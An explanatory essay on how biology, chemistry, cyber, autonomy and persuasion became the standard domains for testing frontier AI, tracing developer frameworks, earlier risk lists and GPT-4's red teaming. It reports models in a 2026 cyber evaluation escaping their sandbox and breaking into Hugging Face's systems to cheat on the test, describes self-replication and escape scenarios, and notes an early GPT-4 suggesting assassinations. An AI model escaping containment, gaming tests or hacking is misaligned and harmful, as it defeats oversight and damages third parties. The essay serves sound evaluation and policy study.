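# How biology, chemistry, cyber, autonomy and persuasion became the standard domains for assessing frontier AI

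## What is the standard list of domains in which frontier AI is assessed?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for a small number of severe dangers, usually before release, and several governments now run tests of their own. The tests cover much the same ground wherever they take place. Testers check whether a model can help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, whether it can hack, whether it can act for long stretches without human direction and, less often, whether it can change what people believe and do. An area of possible harm that gets its own tests in this way is an assessment domain. Five of them make up the usual list, each with its own feared harm:

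- Biology: a person or small group who could not otherwise make a biological weapon does so with a model's help, and an outbreak kills large numbers of people.
- Chemistry: the same kind of actor makes and releases a toxic chemical weapon.
- Cyber: attackers use a model to find and exploit software flaws faster than defenders can repair them, and disable critical services such as power or hospitals.
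- Autonomy: a model acts in ways that its developers can no longer direct or stop, for example by copying itself to other computers, or by speeding up AI research until human oversight falls behind.
- Persuasion: a government, political group or criminal organisation uses a model to manipulate people on a large scale, for example during an election.

Autonomy is the odd one out, since the harm there may need no ill-intentioned human at all.

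### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Some writers also include potential danger in the definition. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), following a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues, defines frontier AI as highly capable AI that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. In practice the two definitions cover roughly the same models, because nobody can rule out such capabilities in a new leading model before testing it.

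A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, whether or not it tends to do it. A model that refuses every harmful request may still have dangerous knowledge that a determined user could extract. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno distinguishes having such a capability from behaving as the model's makers intended, because a model can obey its makers and still be dangerous in the wrong hands, or disobey them and be harmless. He counts a skill as dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm", so an impressive exam score is not enough.

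A threat model describes such a pathway, from a model capability through an actor to a harm. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) traces threat modeling to cybersecurity and national security work. Analysts can start with a catastrophe and ask how a model might help cause it, or start with what models can do and ask how someone might misuse it. The Forum recommends combining the two approaches.

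Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with other available means. A test of the model alone cannot measure uplift, because it depends on what the person could already do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which independent experts grade nine AI companies, therefore has separate items for dangerous capability evaluations and for controlled experiments on how far AI increases users' ability to cause harm.

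In red teaming, testers adopt an attacker's aims and probe a system in a structured way. Red teaming is more open-ended than an evaluation with fixed questions, and testers use it to look for unexpected abilities and ways around a model's protections.

A capability threshold is a level of capability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Developers publish these thresholds in policies called frontier safety frameworks.

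### One assessment, worked through

To assess whether a new model adds to the danger of a biological attack, a developer would first write a threat model. It would specify an actor, such as a person with an undergraduate science degree and modest funds, and a harm, such as the release of a known biological weapon. The developer would then identify what currently stops that person. A model that explains and troubleshoots might make up for a lack of skill, but a model that produces text cannot supply materials or equipment. CSIS compares the actor to someone on a ladder with missing rungs, some of which AI can fill in.

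In the cheapest tests, the model answers questions on its own. Biologists write the questions, and the developer compares the model's answers with those of experts. A poor score is fairly good evidence that the model will not help much with harder work. A high score is weaker evidence that it will, since a patient person with a search engine might find the same answers.

In an uplift trial, the developer recruits people who resemble the actor in the threat model and randomly assigns them to two groups. One group gets the model and the internet, and the other gets only the internet. Both groups attempt the same task, which stands in for the dangerous one, and graders score the results.

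CSIS cites a study of this type in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol than people with only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The odds for the group with the model would be 4.7 times that, or 1.175, which is a success rate of 1.175 / 2.175, or about 54%.

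Someone who can write a protocol may still be unable to carry it out. In a separate trial, 153 people did the work in a real laboratory, and the researchers found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed its several stages. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerned writing protocols. A trial of that size can miss a modest effect. The models in it also date from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about those of late 2026.

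Next the developer compares its evidence with the threshold. OpenAI places a model at its "High" level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices (people with a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help in creating known threats. Anthropic's wording is similar. OpenAI compares this help with what people could do using the tools available in 2021, while Amazon compares it with what they could do using other public research and existing tools such as internet search. The choice of baseline can change the verdict, because a rival's release of a similar model reduces a model's uplift over currently available tools but not its uplift over a fixed 2021 baseline. The Frontier Model Forum warns that comparing models with current tools can lead to "risk creep", in which each new model adds little to the one before while the total danger keeps rising.

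There is also no formula that turns an odds ratio into "High". METR, a US nonprofit that tests AI models, has collected biology thresholds from developers' policies, and only xAI's includes a numerical cut-off. xAI requires its model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry. This measures how well the model refuses, so a model could pass while knowing a great deal. At the other developers, staff judge whether the evidence shows "meaningful" or "significant" help.

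If the developer decides that the model has crossed the threshold, it applies safeguards. It may train the model to decline harmful requests, monitor its outputs and limit who can use it. It also has to protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make the model work, because a thief could use them to strip out the other protections. Red teamers then try to get past the safeguards. The version of Anthropic's policy that METR quotes allows release only if red teaming shows that realistic attackers would be highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help. At OpenAI, a higher threshold called "Critical" triggers safeguards while the model is still in development.

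Assessments in the other domains follow the same order with different tests. Cyber tests come closest to the real harm because the model attacks the same kind of software that a criminal would. A test can even lead to a real attack. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to find information that would help them cheat on the test.

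### What makes the list standard

The list is standard in the loose sense that the same domains recur in developers' frameworks, government texts and the work of public testing institutes, though no standards body issued it.

The best evidence on developers is METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR first made this comparison in August 2024, when METR had only three detailed policies to compare, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By the latest edition, of December 2025, there were twelve. Much of the growth followed the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies promised to publish such policies. METR lists the threat models that each policy covers, and sorting its list into the five domains gives these counts:

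| Domain | Policies covering it, of 12 | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 11 | All but Cohere |
| Chemistry | 9 | Magic and G42 name biology only; Naver writes of "biochemical" weapons |
| Cyber | 10 | Not Naver; Cohere lists malware, but no wider cyber domain |
| Autonomy | 8 | Six name AI research automation; Naver and xAI name loss of control |
| Persuasion | 2 | Google DeepMind and NVIDIA |

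Parts of the table are out of date. METR used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but its index, *Published company policies*, now has version 3.1. OpenAI's entry may change too, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The counts also don't measure how well a company tests. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks against established risk management practice and found that a company adopting every leading practice of its peers would score only 54%, triple the median.

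Government texts cover much the same domains. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act, lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a single incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over a billion dollars of damage, and a model contributed in certain ways. These include giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, and committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The latter clause covers both cyber and autonomy. A White House memorandum of October 2024 instructed the US AI Safety Institute to test, among other things, whether models could automate the building of other models with cyber, biological,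 chemical or autonomous malicious capabilities.

Britain's AI Security Institute has the longest public series of results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts progress in cyber, in chemistry and biology, and in autonomy. It found that models moved from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to some expert-level ones in 2025, and that their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40%. For autonomy, the institute tests simplified versions of AI research and self-replication, along with the skills that lead up to them. It explains its choice of subjects briefly, writing that it has tested models since November 2023 "across domains critical to national security and public safety".

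Agreement among these three groups shows that they share a list, but not that they arrived at it separately, because they borrow from each other. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that legislators use the developers' frameworks as a source and point of reference, and many of the frameworks exist because companies made a promise at a summit of governments.

### Where the lists differ

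Weapons are the most settled domain, though policies group them differently. Six of the twelve policies in METR's comparison use the full CBRN label (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry but puts nuclear and radiological threats in a second tier, for risks that need more research before they can be measured rigorously. Nearly every policy includes cyber, but not always with a threshold. In the version of its policy that METR used, Anthropic promised to study cyber operations but set no threshold for them.

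Autonomy varies most in meaning. OpenAI tracks the risk of a model improving AI systems and puts self-replication in its second tier of risks. Magic, a smaller company that builds coding models, lists both. Meta treats automated AI research as something that could worsen its other listed risks rather than as a separate domain. Two developers that both test for "autonomy" may therefore run quite different tests.

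A few frameworks include harms that most developers handle elsewhere. Cohere, which sells to businesses, lists child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, and NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale. The Frontier Model Forum reserves these frameworks for risks that are severe, credible, hard to reverse and greater with the model than without it.

Persuasion is the least settled of the five. Google DeepMind calls its threshold for harmful manipulation exploratory. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025, when its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that domain, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company said it would deal with the risk by other means, including investigating influence operations and limiting the use of its tools in political campaigns.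 Two months later the Frontier Model Forum named CBRN, cyber and autonomous behaviour as the domains on which consensus was emerging, and left persuasion out. But harmful manipulation is one of only four risks specified in the EU code.

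## Which AI misuse risks did researchers list before 2022, and which survived?

Researchers and officials listed the dangers of AI for years before anyone tested a frontier model for them. Five lists from 2014 to 2021 all include hacking and influence on people. Only one names biological weapons as a concern, none names chemical weapons, and only the oldest includes the dangers now grouped under "autonomy".

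### Who drew up the lists, and how

The oldest list comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he considered what an AI far more capable than people would need to take control of the world, and identified six skills, which he called superpowers. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book's chapter on these skills, intelligence amplification would let the AI improve itself, and strategizing would let it reach distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation would win it human support and help it escape human control. Hacking would give it hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research could produce military force or surveillance, and economic productivity would pay for the rest. Strictly speaking, these are not misuse risks, because they don't involve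 a criminal or terrorist using the AI.

By contrast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers only intentional harm. Its 26 authors came from universities, OpenAI, a security company, a defence think tank and a digital rights group, and they wrote for policymakers and AI researchers. The report grew out of a two-day workshop that Bostrom's institute and two other research centres organised in Oxford in February 2017. After talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, participants worked through possible attacks.

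The report sorts AI misuse into three categories by what an attacker damages. Digital security concerns computer systems, physical security concerns people and infrastructure, and political security concerns a society's ability to debate truthfully and govern itself. The report covers only technology that already existed in some form or was plausible within five years, and it excludes accidents, mass unemployment and races between competing developers.

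Caldwell and three colleagues at University College London (UCL) studied AI-enabled crime. Lewis Griffin led the work, which came from UCL's Dawes Centre for Future Crime, according to the Police Foundation's *AI enabled future crime* (2020). The team collected examples from research papers, news and fiction. In February 2019 it gathered 31 people from universities, companies, the police, defence and government. Small groups ranked about twenty crimes on four scales: the harm done, the gain to the criminal, how feasible the crime was and how hard it would be to stop. The study was meant to let policymakers act before new kinds of crime took hold, according to UCL's *‘Deepfakes’ ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020).

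The US Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise Congress and the President. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired its fifteen members, who were technologists, national security professionals, business executives and academics. Part I of NSCAI's *Final Report* names five threats that the United States already faced from adversaries or soon would: information operations, the harvesting of personal data, cyberattacks, attacks on AI systems themselves, and biotechnology.

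The broadest list appeared in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, wrote it for organisations that build language models and for the wider public. They gathered risks from AI ethics, AI safety, race and gender studies, linguistics, civil society reports and the news, added some from their own experience, and marked each one as "observed" or "anticipated". The paper lists 21 risks in six areas, and only four involve someone who sets out to do harm.

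### What carried over

The table compares the five lists with the domains now in use. A dash means the item is not a category or named threat in that list, though the source may mention it in passing.

| Danger | Bostrom, 2014 | Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | UCL, 2020 | Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | NSCAI, 2021 | Standard list now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Hacking | Digital security | Phishing, automated attacks | Code for cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Yes |
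| Influence on people | Social manipulation | Propaganda, fake video | Impersonation, fake news | Disinformation, scams | Information operations | Sometimes |
| Drones and other physical attacks | Military force, through technology research | Physical security | Driverless vehicles, attack drones | – | Drone swarms, in the summary | No |
| Surveillance and loss of privacy | Surveillance, through technology research | State surveillance | Blackmail, stalking | Privacy leaks, surveillance | Data harvesting | No |
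| Discrimination | – | – | – | Yes, a leading area | – | Rarely |
| Attacks on AI systems | – | Poisoned data, misleading inputs | Poisoned data, disruption | – | Adversarial AI | Not a domain |
| Biological weapons | – | – | – | – | Engineered pathogens | Yes |
| Chemical weapons | – | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Escape from human control | A use of hacking and manipulation | – | – | – | – | Yes, under autonomy |
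| AI that improves AI | Intelligence amplification | – | – | – | – | Yes, under autonomy |

Hacking has the most continuous history of these risks, and the argument for including it has changed little. Brundage and colleagues illustrated it with phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or money. Mass phishing emails take little effort to send but rarely work. Messages tailored to one person work much better, but somebody has to research the victim and write them. If AI does that work, an attacker can send tailored messages to many people. They cited an automated system, built by security researchers, that wrote tailored tweets and got a high rate of clicks.

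Influence on people was, if anything, a more prominent worry than cyberattacks. The UCL workshop ranked faked audio and video as the most serious AI crime, put AI-written fake news among the top six, and placed automated cyberattacks in the middle group. Brundage and colleagues expected that protecting people from manipulation would be much harder than protecting computers. In 2019, fears of automated disinformation also led OpenAI to release its language model GPT-2 in stages. Even so, persuasion does not have a firm place on the present list.

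Physical attack, including by drones, did not become a standard domain, though it was prominent in early lists. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* made it one of three domains in 2018, when the Islamic State was already attacking with cheap hobby drones. In one of the paper's scenarios, a cleaning robot carries a bomb into a ministry and kills the finance minister. The UCL workshop ranked driverless vehicles used as weapons among its six most serious crimes. As late as 2021, the commission's *Final Report Executive Summary* listed drone swarms and missiles alongside cyberattacks and disinformation.

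Drones most likely dropped out because developers were testing chatbots by 2023, and testers would learn little about the danger from drones by questioning a chatbot. A drone attack depends on hardware and on narrow software for navigation and face recognition, and Brundage and colleagues noted that anyone could already find that software free online.

Discrimination and privacy were left out more because their harms were considered less severe. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest statement of this reason. It proposed a list of dangerous capabilities for developers to test. It noted that existing tests already covered racial and gender bias, toxicity and truthfulness, and called for new tests for harm on a far larger scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Will Hawkins and Iason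 Gabriel, two of the DeepMind researchers behind the 2021 taxonomy, also co-wrote this paper, so the narrowing was unlikely to be an oversight.

Researchers continued to study older concerns such as discrimination in a separate literature. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks drawn from many published lists, started from a later version of the DeepMind taxonomy, partly because that taxonomy was among the most cited. But discrimination fell outside the type of test that companies came to attach to decisions about releasing a model. That exclusion is open to question, because a threshold of mass death leaves out harms that are small for each person but affect millions.

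Attacks on AI systems survived as a way of testing them. Brundage and colleagues recommended that developers borrow red teaming from computer security, and NSCAI wanted dedicated red teams to try to break the government's own AI systems. Frontier developers now red-team their own models.

### Biology and self-replication before 2022

Biology received some attention. NSCAI warned that AI might let someone engineer a pathogen to be lethal or to target people with a particular genetic profile. The commissioners had the COVID-19 pandemic and China in mind. They singled out BGI, a Chinese genomics company with very large collections of genetic data, and asked the government to revise its National Biodefense Strategy.

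The commission was most concerned about a rival state with scientists and laboratories, which would use AI as a design tool. Developers now test for a different threat, in which AI explains to a novice how to make something already known. An uplift trial with students would therefore provide almost no evidence about a state programme.

In 2018 Brundage and colleagues mostly treated biology as a source of precedents. They recommended studying how governments and scientists had controlled biological, chemical and nuclear technology, which are all dual-use, meaning they have both peaceful and harmful uses. They cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists promoted a moratorium on some genetic experiments. They also thought the dispute over gain-of-function research, which makes organisms more dangerous to study them, was a good model for debating what AI researchers should publish.

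None of their scenarios involves a biological or chemical weapon, although a specialist from a biorisk organisation attended the workshop. The closest is a remark that some countries were restricting acid sales after a series of acid attacks. They also judged attacks on facilities holding weapons of mass destruction to be the least likely kind, because the organisations with most to lose would be the first to adopt good defences. The crimes that the UCL groups ranked included no biological or chemical attacks either. Among the 21 DeepMind risks, weapons appear as something a model might write code for.

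Biology may be missing from these lists because they covered only the near term, not because the writers thought it unimportant. Brundage and colleagues looked at most five years ahead, and Weidinger and colleagues excluded capabilities they expected to be several years away. In 2017 no language model could have helped anyone in a laboratory.

Researchers wrote even less about self-replication before 2022. In a 2018 scenario, self-copying ransomware spreads through household devices and phones, but a criminal gang wrote it and collects the money. Bostrom's list includes a model that escapes on its own initiative. He did not list copying as a separate skill, but he covered the steps involved, since his AI hacks its way to hardware, earns money and gets free of its makers. Shevlane and colleagues described almost the same sequence in 2023 under the name "self-proliferation", in which a model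 breaks out of its environment, earns revenue, buys computing power and uses it to run other AI systems.

Bostrom's intelligence amplification likewise resembles what developers now call AI research automation. The commentary in *Superintelligence 8* suggests that it matters more than the other five skills, because an AI that is good at improving AI could give itself the rest. It adds that an AI with plenty of money and ordinary human persuasive ability could instead get human researchers to do the work. Weidinger and colleagues knew Bostrom's book but explicitly excluded risks that depend on superintelligence.

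### Two lines of descent

The five lists point to two traditions behind today's standard domains. In the first, security researchers ask how much a new tool adds to a hostile person's power. Most of the lists from 2018 to 2021 belong to this tradition, but the DeepMind taxonomy owes more to research on ethics and society. In the second, researchers such as Bostrom ask what an AI could do if nobody controlled it. Cyber and persuasion appear in both traditions because breaking into computers and winning people over would help both a criminal and an escaping AI. Biological and chemical weapons come mainly from the security tradition, and autonomy comes from the writing on loss of control.

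Shevlane and colleagues explicitly considered misuse and misalignment together. They cited Brundage and colleagues on misuse and recent work on misalignment, in which an AI system fails to pursue the goals its makers want and may do harm that no one intended. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that it is misused or misaligned, so developers can use the same hacking test for either risk.

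The traditions differ more in their arguments than in the people involved. Five of the 21 authors in 2023 had also worked on the 2018 report: Shahar Avin, Jack Clark, Allan Dafoe, Sebastian Farquhar and Ben Garfinkel. Several researchers known for work on controlling advanced AI attended the 2017 workshop, as did Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic. Some of the people who wrote the newer categories were therefore familiar with the older ones, but this overlap doesn't establish how much they relied on them.

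### What 2022 and 2023 added

The earlier lists only partly explain today's domains. Cyber was prominent then and is well established now, but persuasion's place is less secure and drones have dropped out. The weapons domains are the hardest to explain this way. Only NSCAI had named biology, yet nearly every developer's policy now covers it. Chemistry gained attention in 2022, when researchers showed that a drug-discovery model could generate toxic molecules.

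AI systems had also changed. Brundage and colleagues had in mind many separate systems, such as one to imitate voices, another to steer drones and another to find flaws in software. By 2023 a single general-purpose model could write code, argue a case and answer questions about chemistry, and its developers often did not know what it could do until they had trained it. They therefore had a reason to check one model for several dangers before release. Testers could also check whether an existing model could escape or copy itself, which Bostrom had discussed in connection with a hypothetical superintelligence.

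One older idea did carry over to the new domains almost unchanged. Brundage and colleagues argued that AI would let more people carry out a given attack by giving low-skilled individuals abilities that had previously required expertise. Their example was a self-aiming long-range rifle. Developers now make the same argument about novices and biological weapons.

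## What did OpenAI's testers examine in GPT-4, and why those areas?

OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the language model that later powered ChatGPT, in August 2022. Over the following months, more than 50 outside experts tried to get harmful answers from it. OpenAI released the model in March 2023 with a system card, a document in which a developer describes a model's risks, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. The *GPT-4 System Card* covers twelve areas, from invented facts to nuclear weapons.

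Nine months later, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI named four "tracked categories", the domains it committed to evaluating. The table matches them by subject with the card's twelve areas.

| Area in the GPT-4 card | What OpenAI looked at | Tracked category, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | False or invented statements | None |
| Harmful content | Hate speech, self-harm advice, help with planning violence | None |
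| Harms of representation, allocation and quality of service | Stereotypes, and worse answers for some groups and languages | None |
| Disinformation and influence operations | Propaganda and misleading messages | Persuasion |
| Proliferation of conventional and unconventional weapons | Nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons | CBRN |
| Privacy | Identifying people by combining scattered data | None |
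| Cybersecurity | Finding and exploiting software flaws, phishing | Cybersecurity |
| Potential for risky emergent behaviors | Long-term planning, gaining power and resources, self-replication | Model autonomy |
| Interactions with other systems | What GPT-4 could do with extra tools | None |
| Economic impacts | Job losses, inequality | None |
| Acceleration | Whether the release would speed up a race between developers | None |
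| Overreliance | Users trusting the model too much | None |

### How the testing ran

OpenAI began recruiting testers in August 2022. That autumn it contacted Paul Röttger, who co-founded a company that detects toxic content. Röttger told Smith (2023), in *'The risk surface is massive'*, that he asked the model for things like a recruitment message for Al Qaeda and reported any harmful answer. OpenAI then adjusted the model, and when he tried the same prompt later, it refused.

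For *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article, Murgia (2023) interviewed more than a dozen testers, including academics, teachers, lawyers, risk analysts and security researchers. Each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, and most earned about $100 an hour. If those hours were typical, 50 testers spent between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, which is not much for twelve areas.

OpenAI gave its testers loose instructions. Nathan Labenz, who runs a video-editing start-up, later published an email in which the company encouraged testers to go beyond existing uses of the technology and explore new products. According to Sherwood News' *The crash test dummies for new AI models*, he once posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, and the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, whom it named.

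Labenz was using an early version with few safeguards. OpenAI reported on both that version and the one it released, but drew its descriptions of risk mostly from the early version because it showed what the model could do with minimal safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that a model's underlying capabilities remain latent after safeguards are added.

The company also ran automated tests for hate speech, self-harm advice and illegal advice. The experts' findings helped it decide which of these tests to build and informed further training. For example, according to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI collected extra data to teach GPT-4 to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals.

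### Why these areas?

OpenAI recruited testers mainly from thirteen fields: fairness, alignment research, trust and safety (work against abuse on online platforms), disinformation, chemistry, biorisk, cybersecurity, nuclear risks, economics, human-computer interaction, law, education and healthcare.

OpenAI gave two reasons for its choice and noted that there were others. It picked areas where earlier AI systems had shown risks and areas where users were increasingly interested in applying language models. For the earlier risks, it cited the 2021 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues and its own study of models that write code. Those two sources largely explain the tests for bias, disinformation, privacy and insecure code. The choice of law, education and healthcare is consistent with user interest.

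Neither reason explains the weapons tests well. Weidinger and colleagues had not listed biological or chemical weapons among their 21 risks, and few customers were asking for help with nuclear physics. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* offers a better explanation, which is that experts let OpenAI test high-risk areas that need "niche expertise to evaluate". Only a chemist can tell whether a synthesis route would work, for example, whereas an ordinary employee can recognise a racist joke. OpenAI also wanted to assess risks that would become relevant with very advanced AI, such as power-seeking. The report gave only four examples of the experts' fields: long-term alignment risks, cybersecurity, biorisk and international security. This list is much closer to today's standard domains than the full one in the system card.

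OpenAI started with a guess about which areas were most dangerous, tested those, and adjusted as it went. It chose testers for their research or professional experience, and acknowledged that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries and that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that were "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms". In a footnote, it warned readers not to take the twelve areas as an ideal classification, and conceded that such a warning would not stop the list from favouring some points of view.

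The testers' own accounts support this. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi and the only African on the team, told Murgia that the model had once talked to him like a white person and gave prejudiced answers about particular groups. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, wrote prompts in both English and Farsi and found more invented names, numbers and events in the Farsi answers. A team with more people like them would probably have found more faults of this kind, just as a team with several weapons specialists was bound to produce findings about weapons.

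The admission is more useful than the two stated reasons for understanding how the list formed, because it suggests that biological and nuclear risks were on the agenda partly because people close to OpenAI were already worried about them. It does not show that the worry was misplaced, and OpenAI did not say who first proposed the weapons tests. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* credits only one employee, the research scientist Sarah Shoker, with testing on non-proliferation, humanitarian law and national security.

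### What the testers found on weapons

For the weapons tests, OpenAI used NATO's definition of proliferation, which covers attempts by states or other groups to develop, acquire or move nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological weapons, or the materials for them. Gaulkin (2023) wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* that this may have been the first time anyone had cited the definition in launching a Silicon Valley product.

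In the main experiment, testers chose a set of questions and put them to both GPT-4 and search engines. Research with GPT-4 was faster, in some cases by several hours, and no less accurate. Most of the information was public but hard to find, and GPT-4 presented it in a form non-experts could understand. OpenAI concluded that the model would be most useful to individuals and groups without formal scientific training.

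This was a weak forerunner of the uplift trial. OpenAI did not report the number of questions or testers, or how long each search took. It also drew a conclusion about novices from work done by specialists, who know what to ask and can spot a wrong answer. Gaulkin wrote that no one had rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods.

Some findings were worrying. GPT-4 could criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials and name companies more likely to break US export rules. It identified mutations that change how harmful a pathogen is. It also reworked some biochemical compounds already described online, though testers could not get it to engineer new ones.

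GPT-4's answers were often too vague to use, impractical or wrong, particularly when a tester asked for instructions with several steps. Longer answers contained more errors, and the errors sounded convincing. OpenAI pointed out that a weapon-maker needs more than information, and that export controls and licences make materials and equipment hard to get. It judged that access to GPT-4 was not enough to let someone build such a weapon. The testers did not try to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model for that purpose.

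OpenAI's finding about new substances probably refers to GPT-4 working alone, which would explain why one tester's story seems to contradict it. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, told Murgia that, at his prompting, GPT-4 had proposed a possible chemical weapon, which she described as an entirely new nerve agent. White had connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers.

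In a separate passage on tools, the card describes a very similar set-up. A tester, quite possibly White, linked GPT-4 to a search of the scientific literature, a database of molecules, a program that plans chemical syntheses and a check on what suppliers had for sale. Starting from a harmless leukaemia drug, the system found alternatives that anyone could order, and OpenAI noted that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds. The tester then tried to buy one of the alternatives to the leukaemia drug. The supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognised the tester as a university researcher or had made a mistake. This is a single case, but it shows why testing a chatbot without tools can understate what people will be able to do with it.

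White thought there was already a significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry with the model. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations, who spent about ten hours testing it, was less worried. "I didn't think it was that scary," she told Gaulkin. Unlike White, she had worked on disinformation, hacking and the corruption of military data. Yong-Bee Lim, a biosecurity specialist at the Council on Strategic Risks, read the published findings and saw little help for an attacker who had obtained materials but still had to develop a pathogen or chemical and find a way to spread it.

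### What they found on hacking

The results on hacking were more modest. OpenAI hired outside security experts to test whether GPT-4 could find flaws in software and write exploits, the code that takes advantage of them. The model could explain some flaws if the program fit into its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, but it was poor at writing exploits for them. It was no better than existing tools at scouting a target, breaking in or moving around a network, and it was worse at finding unknown flaws.

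Testers also tried social engineering, in which an attacker deceives people instead of attacking machines. GPT-4 struggled to list suitable targets or to use recent facts about them. But given background information about a target, it wrote realistic messages, and one tester used it to draft phishing emails to the employees of a particular company. Brundage and colleagues had predicted in 2018 that AI would make tailored phishing cheap. The danger, according to OpenAI, was that GPT-4 could lower the cost of some steps of an attack.

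Even so, Kahn told Murgia that she had not expected "quite such a detailed how-to" when she looked at cyberattacks on military systems. She and other security testers found that GPT-4's answers became considerably safer over the months of testing.

OpenAI attributed GPT-4's weakness at hacking to its tendency to invent facts and its limited context window. Developers were already working on both problems, so a poor result in 2023 was little reason to stop testing for hacking ability.

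### Why only some areas became tracked categories

GPT-4's most visible harms were outside the four areas that OpenAI went on to track. Pakzad still found open stereotypes about marginalised groups in later versions of the model. By contrast, GPT-4 was mediocre at hacking, and the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested it, judged it ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources. Of the four areas, its strongest result was in persuasion. Testers thought it could rival human propagandists in many domains, especially with a human editor, yet this is the category that OpenAI later dropped.

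OpenAI chose areas based on the worst harm future models might cause. The company's Aleksander Madry told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the new team's work concerned "catastrophic risk posed by increasingly powerful models". He named the same four areas, along with a separate effort to look for dangers nobody had thought of yet. By that standard, hacking deserved regular retesting even after a weak result, but stereotyping did not qualify despite a strong one, because few people would call the harm catastrophic.

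The choice of areas probably also depended on what testers could examine before release. Overreliance, job losses and a race between developers depend on how millions of people and rival companies respond to a model, which testers cannot observe by questioning it. To study the risk of a race, OpenAI turned to forecasters, who predicted that a further six-month delay and a quieter launch would reduce the pressure to race. OpenAI described this method as still experimental.

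OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* still listed reducing bias, hallucination and misuse as part of the company's overall approach to safety. But these areas were outside the tracked categories, and a bad result in them would not raise the risk level that the framework assigned to a model.

### How far the card was a template

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), published that September for the version of GPT-4 that could interpret images, repeats several of the first card's headings, including harmful content, privacy and cybersecurity. It carries over the earlier findings on weapons and self-replication. Repeating those tests was not a main focus, because OpenAI judged that images did not meaningfully change those abilities. The new card also calls the weapons area "CBRN", a label that does not appear among the first card's twelve headings.

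By the time of the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI had expanded outside testing to more than 100 people from 29 countries, who spoke 45 languages between them and worked in four phases. These testers still looked at bias, disinformation, privacy and harmful content, along with new problems such as imitation of a person's voice. OpenAI evaluated the four tracked categories separately under its framework and assigned each a risk level.

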